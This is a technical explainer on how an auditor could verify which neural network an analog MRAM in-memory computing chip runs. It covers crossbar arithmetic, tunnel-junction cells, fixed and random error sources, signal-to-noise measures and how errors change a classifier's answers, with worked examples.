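# Verifying which model an analog MRAM chip is running

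## What an analog MRAM chip does and what an audit asks of it

A neural network computes its answers mostly by multiplying inputs by weights, which are numbers set during training. An ordinary processor fetches the weights from memory each time it needs them, which takes time and energy. An analog in-memory chip multiplies inside the memory itself, by passing currents through cells whose electrical conductance represents the weights. Magnetoresistive random-access memory (MRAM), which stores a bit in the direction of a small magnet, is one of several types of memory that can work this way.

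People who depend on an analog MRAM chip may want to know which model it runs. With a digital processor, an auditor (the party that checks the operator's claim about the model) could in principle run the same model on a second machine and require the operator (the party that runs the chip) to produce the same numbers. An analog chip never returns quite the same numbers, because its cells differ from one another and every reading carries some noise. A network on an analog chip "does not compute quite the same thing" as the digital original, as Yousuf and Lueker-Boden write in *RACE-AIMC* (2026), and each chip makes its own errors. The auditor therefore has to decide how much deviation to allow from a chip running the claimed model, and then consider what else could produce results within that limit. Little published work covers both analog chips and model auditing. Engineers measure analog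 chips to make them accurate, while methods for auditing models mostly assume digital hardware, so many conclusions about auditing an analog chip are inferred by applying findings from one field to the other.

### Multiplying with currents

Matrix multiplications make up between 95% and 99% of the operations in inference (running a trained network, as opposed to training it), according to Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*. A layer of the network takes a list of inputs, the vector x, and a grid of weights, the matrix W, and returns y = Wx. Each output is a sum over all the inputs, with a separate weight for each. With two inputs and two outputs this might be:

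y₁ = 3x₁ + 1x₂
y₂ = 2x₁ + 4x₂

For the input (1, 2) the outputs are 5 and 10.

A crossbar computes this sum with a grid of wires and a memory cell at every crossing. Each input is a voltage on a row, and each output is the current at the bottom of a column. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so each cell does one multiplication. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, by Kirchhoff's current law, so the current from column j is Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + …, where G is the conductance of a cell and V is the voltage on its row.

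Let one unit of input be 0.1 volts and one unit of weight 1 microsiemens (the siemens is the unit of conductance, the inverse of the ohm). The input (1, 2) becomes 0.1 V and 0.2 V. In the first column, the cells conduct 3 and 1 microsiemens, so they pass 0.3 and 0.2 microamperes, and the column's wire carries their sum, 0.5 microamperes. In the second column, the cells conduct 2 and 4 microsiemens, so the wire carries 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 microamperes. One unit of output corresponds to 0.1 microamperes, so the columns give 5 and 10. The whole calculation takes one step, as it would with hundreds of rows.

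The weakness is that nothing in the physics corrects an error in a cell's conductance, so the error carries through to the output. If the cell that should conduct 4 microsiemens conducts 4.2, the second column carries 1.04 microamperes and the output is 10.4 instead of 10.

Real layers are often larger than the array, so the chip has to process them in pieces. Moureaux, Lopes Temporao and Abreu Araujo (2026), in *Multibit neural inference in a N-ary crossbar architecture*, simulated a 4×4 crossbar that needed 6,272 separate operations to process a layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs. Each output was the sum of 196 readings, each with its own error.

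### The magnetic tunnel junction

An MRAM cell gets its conductance from a magnetic tunnel junction: two magnetic layers with an insulating film between them, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. One layer keeps its magnetization, and a write current can flip the other's. When the two point the same way (the parallel state) the junction has a low resistance, R_P. When they point in opposite directions (the antiparallel state) it has a high resistance, R_AP. The usual measure of the gap is the tunnel magnetoresistance, or TMR:

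TMR = (R_AP − R_P) / R_P

Carletti, Song and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy, High-Performance In-Memory Computing*, measured a median TMR of about 170% over 64 dies on one wafer. The high resistance is therefore only 2.7 times the low one, so an "off" cell still passes 37% of the current of an "on" cell.

The two types of MRAM differ in how they write. Spin-transfer torque (STT) MRAM has two-terminal cells and sends the write current through the junction. Spin-orbit torque (SOT) MRAM has three-terminal cells and sends the write current through a strip of heavy metal beside the junction, so only the weaker read current crosses the junction's insulating film.

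In both types, a small junction can usually hold only two states, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications*. The weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the example above would need a memory with several levels per cell, such as resistive RAM (RRAM), which stores its state in the resistance of a material. Some experimental junctions have more states. Those that Moureaux and colleagues simulated have four, but their resistances all lie between 9,357 and 9,900 ohms, a spread of less than 6%.

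The common way around the limit is to use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other. Carletti and colleagues use a parallel conductance of 660 nanosiemens in one simulation. With a TMR of 170%, the antiparallel conductance is about 244 nanosiemens, and the pairs give the following values.

| Weight | Positive cell | Negative cell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | parallel, 660 nS | antiparallel, 244 nS | +416 nS |
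| 0 | antiparallel, 244 nS | antiparallel, 244 nS | 0 |
| −1 | antiparallel, 244 nS | parallel, 660 nS | −416 nS |

If a column holds the weights +1 and 0 and both rows are at 0.1 V, the positive cells together pass 90.4 nanoamperes and the negative cells 48.9. The difference is 41.6 nanoamperes (calculated before rounding), exactly what a single weight of +1 should give, so the leakage of the "off" cells has cancelled. The cancellation is exact only if the cells are identical.

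Two cells in the parallel state would also make a zero, because any pair with equal conductances does. *ReRAM-aware Model Finetuning addressing I-V Non-linearity and Retention Errors* (2026) illustrates this for resistive memory. For networks whose weights are only −1 and +1, Liu and colleagues also describe a scheme that uses one cell per weight and subtracts a shared reference column. A dump of a chip's bits therefore means little without the rule that maps weights to cells, and two chips with different bits may hold the same network.

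A model with 32-bit weights cannot go onto these cells unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that a small image classifier lost most of its accuracy when they rounded its weights to −1, 0 and +1. When they trained it with the rounding in place, it reached 98.2% on handwritten digits, against 99.2% for the full-precision version. But the retrained network has different weights from the original and computes a different function. An audit therefore needs a digital specification (the weight file, the network structure and the number format) of the version meant for the chip. If the operator names only the original model, the audit will compare the chip with the wrong network, even if every cell works correctly.

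### From digital input to digital answer

The crossbar handles only the multiplication. A digital-to-analog converter first turns each input number into a voltage. An amplifier at the foot of the column turns the current into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns that voltage into a number. Digital circuits then add up the results from the pieces of a large layer, add the layer's bias terms (constants that also come from training) and apply the activation function, a nonlinear rule such as replacing every negative number with zero. The result goes to the next layer's crossbars as input. *Monolithic In-Memory Computing Microprocessor* (Kwon, Myung and colleagues, 2025) describes a Samsung chip that contains this whole path.

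An ADC rounds its input to a whole number of steps, each called a least significant bit (LSB). Suppose the step is 0.1 microamperes. The faulty column from the example, with 1.04 microamperes instead of 1.0, still reads 10, so the error doesn't show. At 1.06 microamperes it would read 11, and the error would appear as 0.1 microamperes instead of 0.06. An auditor who sees only the ADC's output must judge the cells from these rounded values. To save power and area, Carletti and colleagues replace the ADC with a comparator that reports only whether the column's result is positive or negative, so the auditor gets one bit per reading.

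Part of the model runs outside the crossbar. In networks with such coarse weights, the first and last layers generally run in 16-bit digital arithmetic, according to Carletti and colleagues, and the bias terms and activation functions are digital too. Inspecting only the MRAM cells, even all of them, would therefore miss part of the model.

### Three claims in one sentence

"This chip runs model M" can mean three things. The storage claim is that the chip holds the weights in M's specification. The computation claim is that the chip computes what those weights specify, within some tolerance. The identity claim is that the answers people receive come from M. The three claims need different evidence, and any of them can be false while another is true.

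The 2×2 crossbar can show this if we use it as a classifier that picks the larger output. For the input (5, 2), the correct outputs are 17 and 18, so it should pick the second class. If the second column's amplifier reads two units low, the chip returns 17 and 16 and picks the first class, even though every cell holds the right weight. The storage claim is then true, but the computation claim is false. Something similar happens on real hardware. Kwon and colleagues lost nearly 10% of their accuracy on handwritten digits when they skipped one calibration step, which corrects for the chip's measured errors without changing the crossbar weights.

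If the amplifier is then repaired and the weight 4 is overwritten with a 3, the input (1, 2) gives 5 and 8 instead of 5 and 10, and the classifier still picks the second class. An auditor who checked only the chosen class for inputs like this one would not notice that the storage claim was false. The input (5, 2) exposes the change because it now gives 17 and 16 instead of 17 and 18, so the classifier picks the first class instead of the second.

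But the bad amplifier produced the same numbers, so the auditor cannot tell from that reading alone whether a weight was altered or a circuit is faulty. The difference matters because an altered weight is deliberate and a faulty circuit is probably an accident. The input (1, 1) distinguishes them. The second output should be 6, but the altered weight gives 5 and the bad amplifier gives 4. Real arrays have thousands of cells and noise on every reading, so distinguishing them this way takes many more inputs.

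The identity claim can fail while the other two hold. An operator might present a chip with the right weights and sound arithmetic while sending customers' queries to another processor. The inspection would be accurate, but it would not show which model answers those queries. The reverse case is less clear. Carletti and colleagues found in simulation that networks kept their accuracy when up to 2% of write operations failed. Strictly speaking, a chip with such failures does not hold the specified weights, but most people would say that it runs the model.

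### Who would want to check

A buyer has the clearest reason to audit a chip, because fitting a model to the precision of analog hardware affects its accuracy. Peddie advises software vendors to test an analog accelerator on their own models for this reason. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden write that a designer who picks one of several chips storing the same classifier and trusts it blindly has no guarantee of how often that chip will be wrong. A buyer therefore mostly needs the computation claim checked for the particular unit delivered.

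A safety regulator would need more than that. Mythic, which makes analog chips, acquired the German processor company Videantis in January 2026. Videantis's digital technology runs in the rear-view cameras of more than 30 million cars. Its managing director told Harold (2026, *Mythic and Videantis*) that the technology is ASIL-qualified; ASIL is the car industry's scale of safety requirements. The camera could support emergency braking. If analog chips take over such work, a regulator who has approved one network will want to know that the cars on the road still run it after years of heat and vibration and after every update.

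In the third case, which is hypothetical so far, two parties agree to keep certain models out of certain uses, and one of them wants proof. EnCharge AI, another maker of analog chips, works with the US Department of Defense on autonomous systems that run on batteries with limited network access. An outsider can't easily observe such a machine's queries, so the evidence would have to come from the chip. This is the only one of the three cases where the auditor should expect the operator to cheat.

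### The hardware in late 2026

Most companies that sell or have announced analog AI chips don't use MRAM. TetraMem stores weights in multi-level RRAM. In *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, Peddie (2026) reports that the company's 22-nanometre MLX200 has passed validation in silicon, and that TetraMem has just finished designing and sent for manufacture the MLX300, which holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. EnCharge announced its EN100, which computes with switched capacitors, in May 2025 but has not disclosed any shipments, price or benchmarks, and Peddie treats it as not yet in volume production. Mythic keeps weights in flash memory. On its home page, *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, the company calls its technology "available today", offers evaluation kits and lists its next processor, the Vanguard M2, for 2027.

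MRAM is an established product, and chipmakers already embed it in ordinary logic chips as plain storage. Computing with it has taken longer, partly because its resistance is low. Many low-resistance cells on one wire draw a large current, which uses up the power that analog computing should save. Samsung's researchers avoided this in 2022 by adding up resistances instead of currents, as Electronics Online's *Samsung demonstrates MRAM-based in-memory computing* reports. Carletti and colleagues instead thickened the insulating film until the resistance reached the megaohm range, though their results for whole networks are simulations based on measured cells.

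Other groups have built single MRAM arrays with their readout circuits. *A Fully Row/Column-Parallel MRAM in-Memory Computing Macro With Memory-Resistance Boosting* describes a 256×512 prototype, and *Compute SNDR-Boosted 22-nm MRAM-Based In-Memory Computing Macro*, by Roy, Ou and colleagues, describes another array. Naveen Verma, a co-author of the second paper, is also chief executive of EnCharge, whose product uses capacitors. Even the Samsung processor, which runs a complete network, stores only about 1.1 million bits of weights, thousands of times too few for a small language model. MRAM analog processors are still research prototypes, so auditing them is mostly preparation for now. One advantage of this early stage is that designers can still decide which internal readings a chip will let an auditor see.

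## How the chip's arithmetic departs from its weights

Part of the error in an analog chip's output is the same every time, because it comes from lasting flaws in that chip's cells, wires and converters. The rest varies from one reading to the next. An auditor can average out the varying part, but can find the lasting part only by comparing the chip's output with the correct result.

### Fixed error and random error

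For one column and one input, the result is:

reading = ideal sum + fixed error + random error

The ideal sum is what the digital specification gives for a given input. The fixed error is the gap between the ideal sum and the average of very many readings on the same chip under the same conditions. The random error is what remains in a single reading, so it averages to zero. Suppose the ideal sum is 10 and five readings, before the ADC rounds them, are 10.6, 10.3, 10.5, 10.2 and 10.4. Their average is 10.4, so the best estimate of the fixed error is 0.4, and the random errors are at most about 0.2.

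If the noise has a mean of zero and is independent from one reading to the next, averaging n readings divides the variance of the random part by n. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive this in *NOVA-CIM*. The typical random error therefore falls by a factor of the square root of n, so 100 readings cut it to a tenth. Averaging reduces only the random part of the error, so more readings will not bring the average from 10.4 down to 10.

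*Noise-Adaptive Analog-Digital Preconditioning* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of whole arrays in the same way. In its model, the fixed part shrinks only when averaged over several independently written copies of the array. Averaging may help a designer who can make several copies, but it doesn't help an auditor, because the average of ten chips can be close to the specification even if none of the ten is.

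The fixed error can be measured. Shah and colleagues simulated analog arrays that helped to solve large systems of equations, with a small digital step to correct the arrays' mistakes. In one test, the solver needed an average of 162.9 iterations when they designed the correction from the digital specification, but 66.8 when they designed it by probing the arrays in use. So the arrays' own errors were large enough to slow the solver, and probing revealed enough about them to improve the correction.

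Some of the fixed error has the same effect as slightly changing the chip's weights. The cell from the earlier example that conducts 4.2 microsiemens instead of 4 in effect holds a weight of 4.2. A chip's effective weights are the weights that best describe what it computes. They never capture the whole error, because changing the weights can't reproduce rounding or clipping (a converter's failure to register anything beyond its range). Using them also means assuming that the chip doesn't drift between readings.

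### Errors in the cells

Device variation, the difference in conductance between cells that should be identical, is fixed once the chip leaves the factory. Carletti and colleagues found that resistance across their 64 dies (a die is the piece of a wafer that becomes a chip) had a standard deviation of about 5% of the mean. When they wrote and read a single cell up to 10¹³ times, its resistance in each state varied by only about 0.1%, roughly a fiftieth of the variation between cells. Liu and colleagues found a wider gap in their devices, with variation of about 10% across 100 cells and 0.1% within one.

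The 5% variation is between dies. Carletti and colleagues expect less within a die, but their simulations applied the full 5% to each cell independently. Over more than 1,000 runs with three types of image classifier, this variation did not reduce accuracy. They also added outliers, cells carrying up to 250 nanoamperes, more than three times the normal current of an "on" cell. One such cell can dominate the output of a small filter, but the networks tolerated outliers as long as they made up less than 2% of the cells.

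A write error is larger than ordinary variation because a junction has only two states, so a failed write leaves the cell holding the opposite bit. In a design with two cells per weight, one failure turns a +1 into a 0, and two turn it into a −1. The error stays until someone rewrites the cell, and a rewrite may produce different errors elsewhere. Carletti and colleagues simulated networks that tolerated a 2% failure rate but lost accuracy sharply once the rate passed 5% to 10%. Even at 2%, 73% of columns with 64 cells would contain at least one wrong bit (1 − 0.98⁶⁴).

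A cell's resistance also depends on the voltage across it. *Boosting room temperature tunnel magnetoresistance in hybrid magnetic tunnel junctions* (2021) reports that the TMR of an ordinary junction with a magnesium oxide film is highest near zero volts and falls as the voltage rises. According to *Frequency driven inversion of tunnel magnetoimpedance in magnetic tunnel junctions* (2016), electrons cross the film with extra energy at higher voltages, which sets off vibrations and magnetic disturbances that weaken the effect. Carletti and colleagues also found that raising the read voltage lowered the resistance of their cells' antiparallel state, while the resistance of the parallel state stayed nearly constant.

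The resistance of an antiparallel cell falls as the voltage across it rises, so doubling the input voltage more than doubles the current. This hardly matters on a chip whose inputs are only on or off, because every active cell gets roughly the same voltage and the designer can allow for the effect. On a chip with graded input voltages, it causes an error that no single set of effective weights describes exactly. The error is the same each time for the same input, so averaging doesn't remove it.

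### Errors in the wires

A column's wire has some resistance, so the current flowing through it reduces the voltage across the cells. Engineers call this IR drop. For example, a column might have 64 of Carletti and colleagues' cells, half in each state, with 0.1 volts on every row and 10 ohms of wire between neighbouring cells. The cell farthest from the foot of the column would lose about 0.9 millivolts, or 0.9% of its voltage, and the column would lose about 0.6% of its current. With cells ten times as conductive, the losses would be roughly ten times as large.

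The voltage drop along the wires depends on where the active cells sit and on how many rows are active, since more active rows mean more current. The same input always produces the same drop. Carletti and colleagues simulated the effect for a wide version of a small image classifier, using cells with parallel-state conductances of 0.66, 6.6 and 66 microsiemens. At the lowest conductance, accuracy stayed high in fairly large arrays even with 10 ohms of wire resistance between neighbouring cells. Accuracy fell more with the more conductive cells. This is a constraint for MRAM because the cells in some other designs conduct hundreds of times as much as those of Carletti and colleagues.

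Parallel circuits can also disturb one another through the power supply. In *A 256-kb Fully Row/Column-parallel 22nm MRAM In-Memory-Computing Macro*, Deaville, Zhang and Verma (2023) describe this interference as data-dependent, and to overcome it they built a readout that takes the difference of two signals. The interference complicates an audit because the error in one column depends on what the rest of the chip is doing at that moment. Unless the whole chip repeats the same work, the error looks like noise.

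### Errors in the converters

An ADC offset shifts every reading from one converter by the same amount. Designers can remove it by subtraction but not by averaging, and Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, assume that they will subtract it digitally. In practice, some error remains after correction. Kwon and colleagues report that calibration brings 95% of errors on the Samsung chip within 1 LSB.

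Rounding is harder to classify. If a column's true value is 10.4 steps and there is no noise, the ADC returns 10 every time, so averaging more readings doesn't help. If there is read noise with a standard deviation of half a step, about 54% of the readings will be 10 and 41% will be 11, with a few at 9 or 12, and their average will be 10.4. Averaging can therefore recover the fraction of a step lost to rounding, but only if there is enough noise to push the readings across the ADC's thresholds.

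Ren and colleagues use the same effect on purpose. Their design replaces the ADC with a circuit that compares the column's current with a random reference many times and counts how often the current is larger. In simulation, the mean squared error fell from 0.0115 with 16 comparisons to 0.0000438 with 4,096, close to the 256-fold reduction expected from averaging.

The size of the rounding error depends on how many bits the converter has. Moureaux and colleagues found in simulation that rounding of inputs and outputs was the main error in their small array at 6 bits or fewer and was negligible above about 10 bits. Converters on a chip tend to have few bits, and Kwon and colleagues use 4.

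A converter can also clip sums that fall outside its range. Kavishwar and Shanbhag show that this is often the right choice, because very large and very small sums are rare and a coarse ADC is more accurate when its steps are concentrated on the common ones. For sums over 256 binary products, their method of placing the thresholds used 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and still gave a more accurate result. A well-designed chip may therefore be wrong on extreme inputs every time, and an auditor who tests with them should expect these errors.

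### Read noise and temperature

Read noise has several physical causes. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) lists shot noise (because current consists of separate electrons), thermal noise (because heat keeps electrons moving), random telegraph noise (sudden jumps between two levels) and 1/f noise (strongest at low frequencies). Averaging n readings divides the variance by n only if the readings are independent. Averaging works well on shot and thermal noise, but less well on random telegraph and 1/f noise if the readings follow one another quickly, because the noise barely changes between them.

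During a short test at a steady temperature, the effect of temperature is part of the fixed error, but that error may differ if the auditor repeats the test a week later. The effect on the junction itself can be small. *Frequency driven inversion of tunnel magnetoimpedance in magnetic tunnel junctions* found only a modest change of resistance with temperature in a laboratory device. But Carletti and colleagues took all their measurements at room temperature, so their figure of 0.1% doesn't show how repeatable a cell is at higher temperatures.

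| Source of error | Fixed or random | Does averaging repeated readings remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Device variation | Fixed | No |
| Write errors | Fixed until the next write | No |
| Voltage drop along wires | Fixed for a given input | No |
| Resistance that changes with voltage | Fixed for a given input | No |
| Power-supply interference | Fixed if the whole chip repeats the same work | Only if the other work varies |
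| ADC offset | Fixed | No, but subtraction does |
| ADC rounding | Fixed for a given column current | Only with enough read noise |
| Temperature | Fixed while the temperature is steady | No |
| Read noise | Random | Yes, though slowly for its low-frequency part |

### How often a column gives the wrong integer

If every input is 0 or 1 and every cell stores one bit, the correct output of a column is the number of "on" cells whose input is 1. But "off" cells also conduct. At a TMR of 170%, three of them together carry 111% of the current of one "on" cell. *STRIDe* (Ahmed and Gupta, 2026) describes how such currents can add up to a false "1". A common remedy is to add a dummy column with only "off" cells and subtract its current from those of the other columns. *STRIDe* points out that this subtraction is imperfect because wire resistance affects the dummy column and the real ones differently.

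We can estimate how often a column still rounds to the wrong integer under the generous assumptions that the subtraction is perfect and device variation is the only error. We consider N active rows with half the cells in each state, a TMR of 170% and independent variation of 5%, and set the conductance of an "on" cell to 1.

- An "off" cell conducts 1/2.7 = 0.370, so one unit of output corresponds to 1 − 0.370 = 0.630.
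- The standard deviation is 0.05 for an "on" cell and 0.05 × 0.370 = 0.0185 for an "off" cell.
- Independent errors add as squares, so the standard deviation of the whole column is √(N/2 × 0.05² + N/2 × 0.0185²) = 0.0377√N.
- Dividing by 0.630 gives 0.0599√N units of output.

The column rounds to the wrong integer when its error exceeds half a unit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of a wrong integer is 2 × [1 − Φ(0.5 / (0.0599√N))], where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

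| Active rows | Standard deviation of the column, in units | Half a unit, in standard deviations | Wrong integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 2.95 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 30% |
| 128 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 46% |

These percentages are the share of wrong results over many chips, columns and inputs, not the chance that a given reading goes wrong. On one chip, the error for a given column and input is fixed, so repeating the reading will return the same wrong integer. A different input uses different cells and so has a different error. If the only random error is the 0.1% that Carletti and colleagues measured, it amounts to 0.01 units in a column with 64 active rows. Only about 4% of the sums would then lie within two standard deviations of a rounding threshold, close enough to be likely to flip between two integers. A real ADC adds noise of its own, so the true share is probably higher.

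The result is sensitive to the assumptions. At Liu and colleagues' 10% variation, eight active rows would be enough to make 14% of the integers wrong. A design with two cells per weight makes fewer errors if the weights are only +1 and −1, because neighbouring sums are then two units apart. In that case, 14% of the integers are wrong with 64 active rows and 30% with 128. If many of the weights can also be 0, neighbouring sums are one unit apart again and the advantage disappears.

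*MIRAGE* (Mukherjee, Pranta and colleagues, 2026) simulated a less idealized array of 64×64 cells, with a TMR of about 120%. The array activates only eight rows at a time, a common way to limit errors. In the version with one cell per bit and a dummy column, the currents for different sums still overlapped substantially. Some of the sense margins (the gaps between the currents for one sum and the next) were negative, so no threshold could separate some neighbouring sums. The 3-bit ADC also has only eight codes for the nine different sums that eight rows can produce.

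That looks much worse than the 0.3% in the table, but the cells are worse too. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that junction diameter varies by 5%, at least in their second design. Conductance is proportional to area, so it varies by about 10%. With that variation and a TMR of 120%, the formula above gives 21% wrong integers for eight rows, before accounting for wires, transistors or the thickness of the insulating film.

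The second design uses two cells per weight and outputs +1, 0 or −1 instead of the exact sum. Two comparisons per column decide whether the sum is clearly positive, near zero or clearly negative. In 1,000 random trials for each output state, this rounding was wrong 5.95% of the time. The errors clustered near the two thresholds, and large sums were nearly always rounded correctly. The network learns during training to work with these coarse outputs, so an auditor would need the thresholds as part of the digital specification, because a calculation with exact sums would describe a different network.

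### Errors that all the cells share

The example assumes that the cells' errors are independent, so a cell that conducts too much tends to offset one that conducts too little. Errors in the same direction add up instead. In the column with 64 active rows, independent errors of 1% have a combined standard deviation of about 0.1 units, but if every cell conducts 1% too much, the column is off by 0.7 units and rounds to the wrong integer. The 0.6% that the column lost to its wires would be nearly enough to make it round incorrectly.

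Moureaux and colleagues compared the two cases in simulated 4×4 arrays. They attribute shared errors to manufacturing differences that affect a whole array, to temperature and to ageing. Both types of error grew in proportion to the size of the disturbance, but shared ones grew faster. In larger arrays both grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and shared errors again grew more. Shared errors probably did not grow in proportion to the number of inputs, as they do in the 64-row column, because the test used random inputs, which can be positive or negative and so partly cancel.

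The effect of a shared error also depends on the circuit. If the dummy column also conducts 1% too much, it cancels over half of the 0.7-unit error. With two cells per weight, a shared increase of 1% makes the output 1% larger, so the output doesn't change when the positive and negative weights balance.

This affects how to interpret the 5% variation between dies. Suppose it combines a shift shared by all cells on a die, with a standard deviation of 4%, and independent variation of 3% between cells (the squares add up to 5²). The independent variation would then make only 8% of integers wrong with 64 active rows, rather than 30%. But a die with a typical shared shift would be off by 2.8 units in every such column unless a dummy column or calibration corrected it. Measuring many cells on the same die would show how much of the variation is shared.

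### Signal-to-noise-plus-distortion ratio

Engineers usually sum up all these errors in one number. Kavishwar and Shanbhag define the compute signal-to-noise ratio as the variance of the ideal output divided by the variance of the error:

SNR = Var(y_ideal) / Var(y_chip − y_ideal)

When the error includes distortion from the circuit, such as the effect of wire resistance, the ratio of the signal's variance to the error's is usually called the signal-to-noise-plus-distortion ratio (SNDR). Both variances are calculated over many weights and inputs. Engineers state SNDR in decibels, as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 20 dB means the signal's variance is 100 times the error's.

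In *Energy-Accuracy Trade-Offs for Resistive In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Roy and Shanbhag (2024) calculated the highest signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio (SNDR) that arrays of MRAM and two other memories could reach, using models they had checked against a 22-nanometre MRAM prototype. The maximum was 18 to 22 dB for all three memories, and MRAM had the lowest for sums of more than 50 products. At that level, the typical error is between a thirteenth and an eighth of the normal spread of the outputs. Conductance variation, wire resistance and mismatched readout circuits limit the SNDR for large outputs, while thermal noise in the ADC limits it for small ones. Increasing the contrast between "on" and "off" cells helps only up to a ratio of about 12, but Carletti and colleagues' cells have a ratio of just 2.7, so more contrast could still help them.

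In the worked example, if each cell in a column of N rows is equally likely to be on or off, the variance of the ideal sum is N/4 and the variance of the error is 0.0599²N. Their ratio, the SNDR, is 70 (18.4 dB) for any N. But the share of wrong integers rises from 0.3% at 8 rows to 46% at 128, because the error spreads out as rows are added while the distance between integers stays the same. An auditor who demands exact integers and one who demands a certain SNDR could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same array.

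On real hardware, the SNDR falls as rows are added because the wires have a larger effect. Roy and colleagues observed this on their 22-nanometre array and recovered 2.7 to 6 dB with a circuit that compensates for the wires. A gain of 6 dB means the variance of the error fell to a quarter of its previous value, so much of the error must have been predictable.

SNDR combines fixed and random error. An auditor can separate them by measuring SNDR twice, once with single readings and once with averages of 100 readings. If half of the error's variance is random and independent between readings, averaging will raise the SNDR by about 3 dB. If nearly all of it is fixed, as Carletti and colleagues' measurements of single cells suggest, the SNDR will hardly change.

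## What the errors do to a network's answers

An error in one column changes the network's answer only if it carries through every later layer and is still large enough at the output to change which answer scores highest. Many errors don't change the answer, and those that do mostly affect inputs for which the top two scores were already close.

### From one column to the final answer

The 2×2 crossbar from the earlier example can serve as the first layer of a small classifier. Digital circuits add a bias of −15 to each of its outputs and replace negative results with zero. A second layer, assumed to be free of errors, multiplies the first result by 5 to get the class A score and the second by 3 to get the class B score. The crossbar cell that should hold a weight of 4 again holds 4.2.

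| Input | Correct column outputs | Second column with the fault | Correct scores (A, B) | Scores with the fault (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 16, 14 | 14.2 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| (6, 2) | 20, 20 | 20.4 | 25, 15 | 25, 16.2 |
| (5, 2) | 17, 18 | 18.4 | 10, 9 | 10, 10.2 |

With the input (5, 1), the activation function removes the error, because the second column stays below 15 with or without it. With (6, 2), the error reaches the final scores, but class A's lead is too large for the error to change the answer. With (5, 2), class A leads by only 1 and the error adds 1.2 to class B, so the answer changes. The margin is the highest score's lead over the next highest.

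Other activation functions absorb errors over different ranges of input. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is an S-shaped function whose output flattens out near −1 and 1. An error that moves its input from 2 to 2.4 changes the output by only 0.02, but one that moves the input from 0 to 0.4 changes it by 0.38. A comparator removes errors completely unless the column's result is close to the threshold, where even a tiny error can flip the bit.

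Wide layers also reduce the effect of errors, because they add up many results and independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 columns each favour the correct class by 1 unit, and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of the columns will favour the wrong class, but the total lead will average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the correct class will practically always win. If all the columns had the same error, nothing would cancel, and the wrong class would win about 16% of the time.

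Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, observed this on a small chip that stores its weights in capacitors instead of MRAM. The chip sorts 64-pixel images of arrows into four directions with a layer of 12 neurons followed by a layer of 4. Each neuron compares two voltages and outputs one bit. In 89% of the cases where a neuron gave the wrong bit, the correct difference between its two voltages was less than 30 millivolts. Most of these errors arose in the first layer. In the second layer, the voltages mostly differed by more than 100 millivolts, while the typical circuit error was about 18 millivolts. The researchers attribute the chip's robustness to these wide gaps.

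The share of answers that flip depends on how many inputs have a small margin between their top two scores. Suppose the error in that margin follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and let f be the share of inputs per unit of margin near zero. The share of answers that flip is then about 0.4 × f × s (the 0.4 is 1/√(2π)), so doubling s roughly doubles it. For example, if the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10, f is 0.1, and an s of 0.5 flips about 2% of the answers.

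Simulations by Yousuf and Lueker-Boden are consistent with this. Their best analog chip classified 81.00% of images correctly, against 81.40% for the digital network. When the digital network took over the 29% of images with the smallest margins, the combined accuracy was also 81.40%, so the chip's errors had practically no effect on its accuracy on the other 71%.

### Samsung's MRAM processor

Kwon and colleagues ran a complete network on Samsung's processor, so their results include the errors of every stage. The chip has 126 crossbars of 128 rows and 64 columns, grouped into 14 engines of nine. Each crossbar has eight 4-bit ADCs, each shared by eight columns that take turns. A column that adds 128 products of +1 or −1 has 129 possible results, but the ADC has only 16 codes, so each code covers about eight results on average. An engine then adds the readings of its nine crossbars, so it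 can handle up to 1,152 inputs at once.

The first calibration step adjusts each group of eight columns that share an amplifier and an ADC. It cancels the amplifier's offset and then tunes a resistance until the measured output is close to the target. This step brings 95% of errors within 1 LSB. If errors larger than 1 LSB occur independently, 37% of the nine-reading sums still include at least one (1 − 0.95⁹).

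The second step corrects whole layers. Layers of different sizes use different numbers of crossbars and so draw different currents from the power supply, which shifts their outputs by different amounts. Kwon and colleagues estimate each shift by feeding in known patterns, then correct it. Without this step, the chip lost nearly 10% of its accuracy on handwritten digits.

With both corrections, an eight-layer classifier trained to tolerate the remaining noise got 97.62% of the digits right on the chip, against 99.45% in software. It therefore made more than four times as many mistakes on the chip (2.38% against 0.55%). In face detection, the chip scored 91.3%, against 92.51% in software. All the face detector's weights fit on the chip, but the images were too large, so an external system had to split them into tiles.

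The layer correction adds no computation when the chip runs, because Kwon and colleagues fold it into the bias parameters that the digital circuits already add. The chip therefore uses bias values that are not in the original weight file. If the file gives a bias of −15 and the layer's readings are 2 units too low, the calibrated chip uses −13. An auditor who compares the biases with the file will find a mismatch even if the chip is running the correct model, and restoring the file's value would make the chip less accurate.

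Other methods change even more of the numbers. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, rewrite each layer as

Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ) (R_in x′) + Wμ

Here μ is the average input, x′ is the input minus that average, and the two R matrices are rotations that spread large values evenly over many cells. The array stores R_out W R_inᵀ instead of W, and digital circuits do the remaining computation, with Wμ added to the bias. In exact arithmetic the answer is the same as before, but the stored weights can be very different from those in the file.

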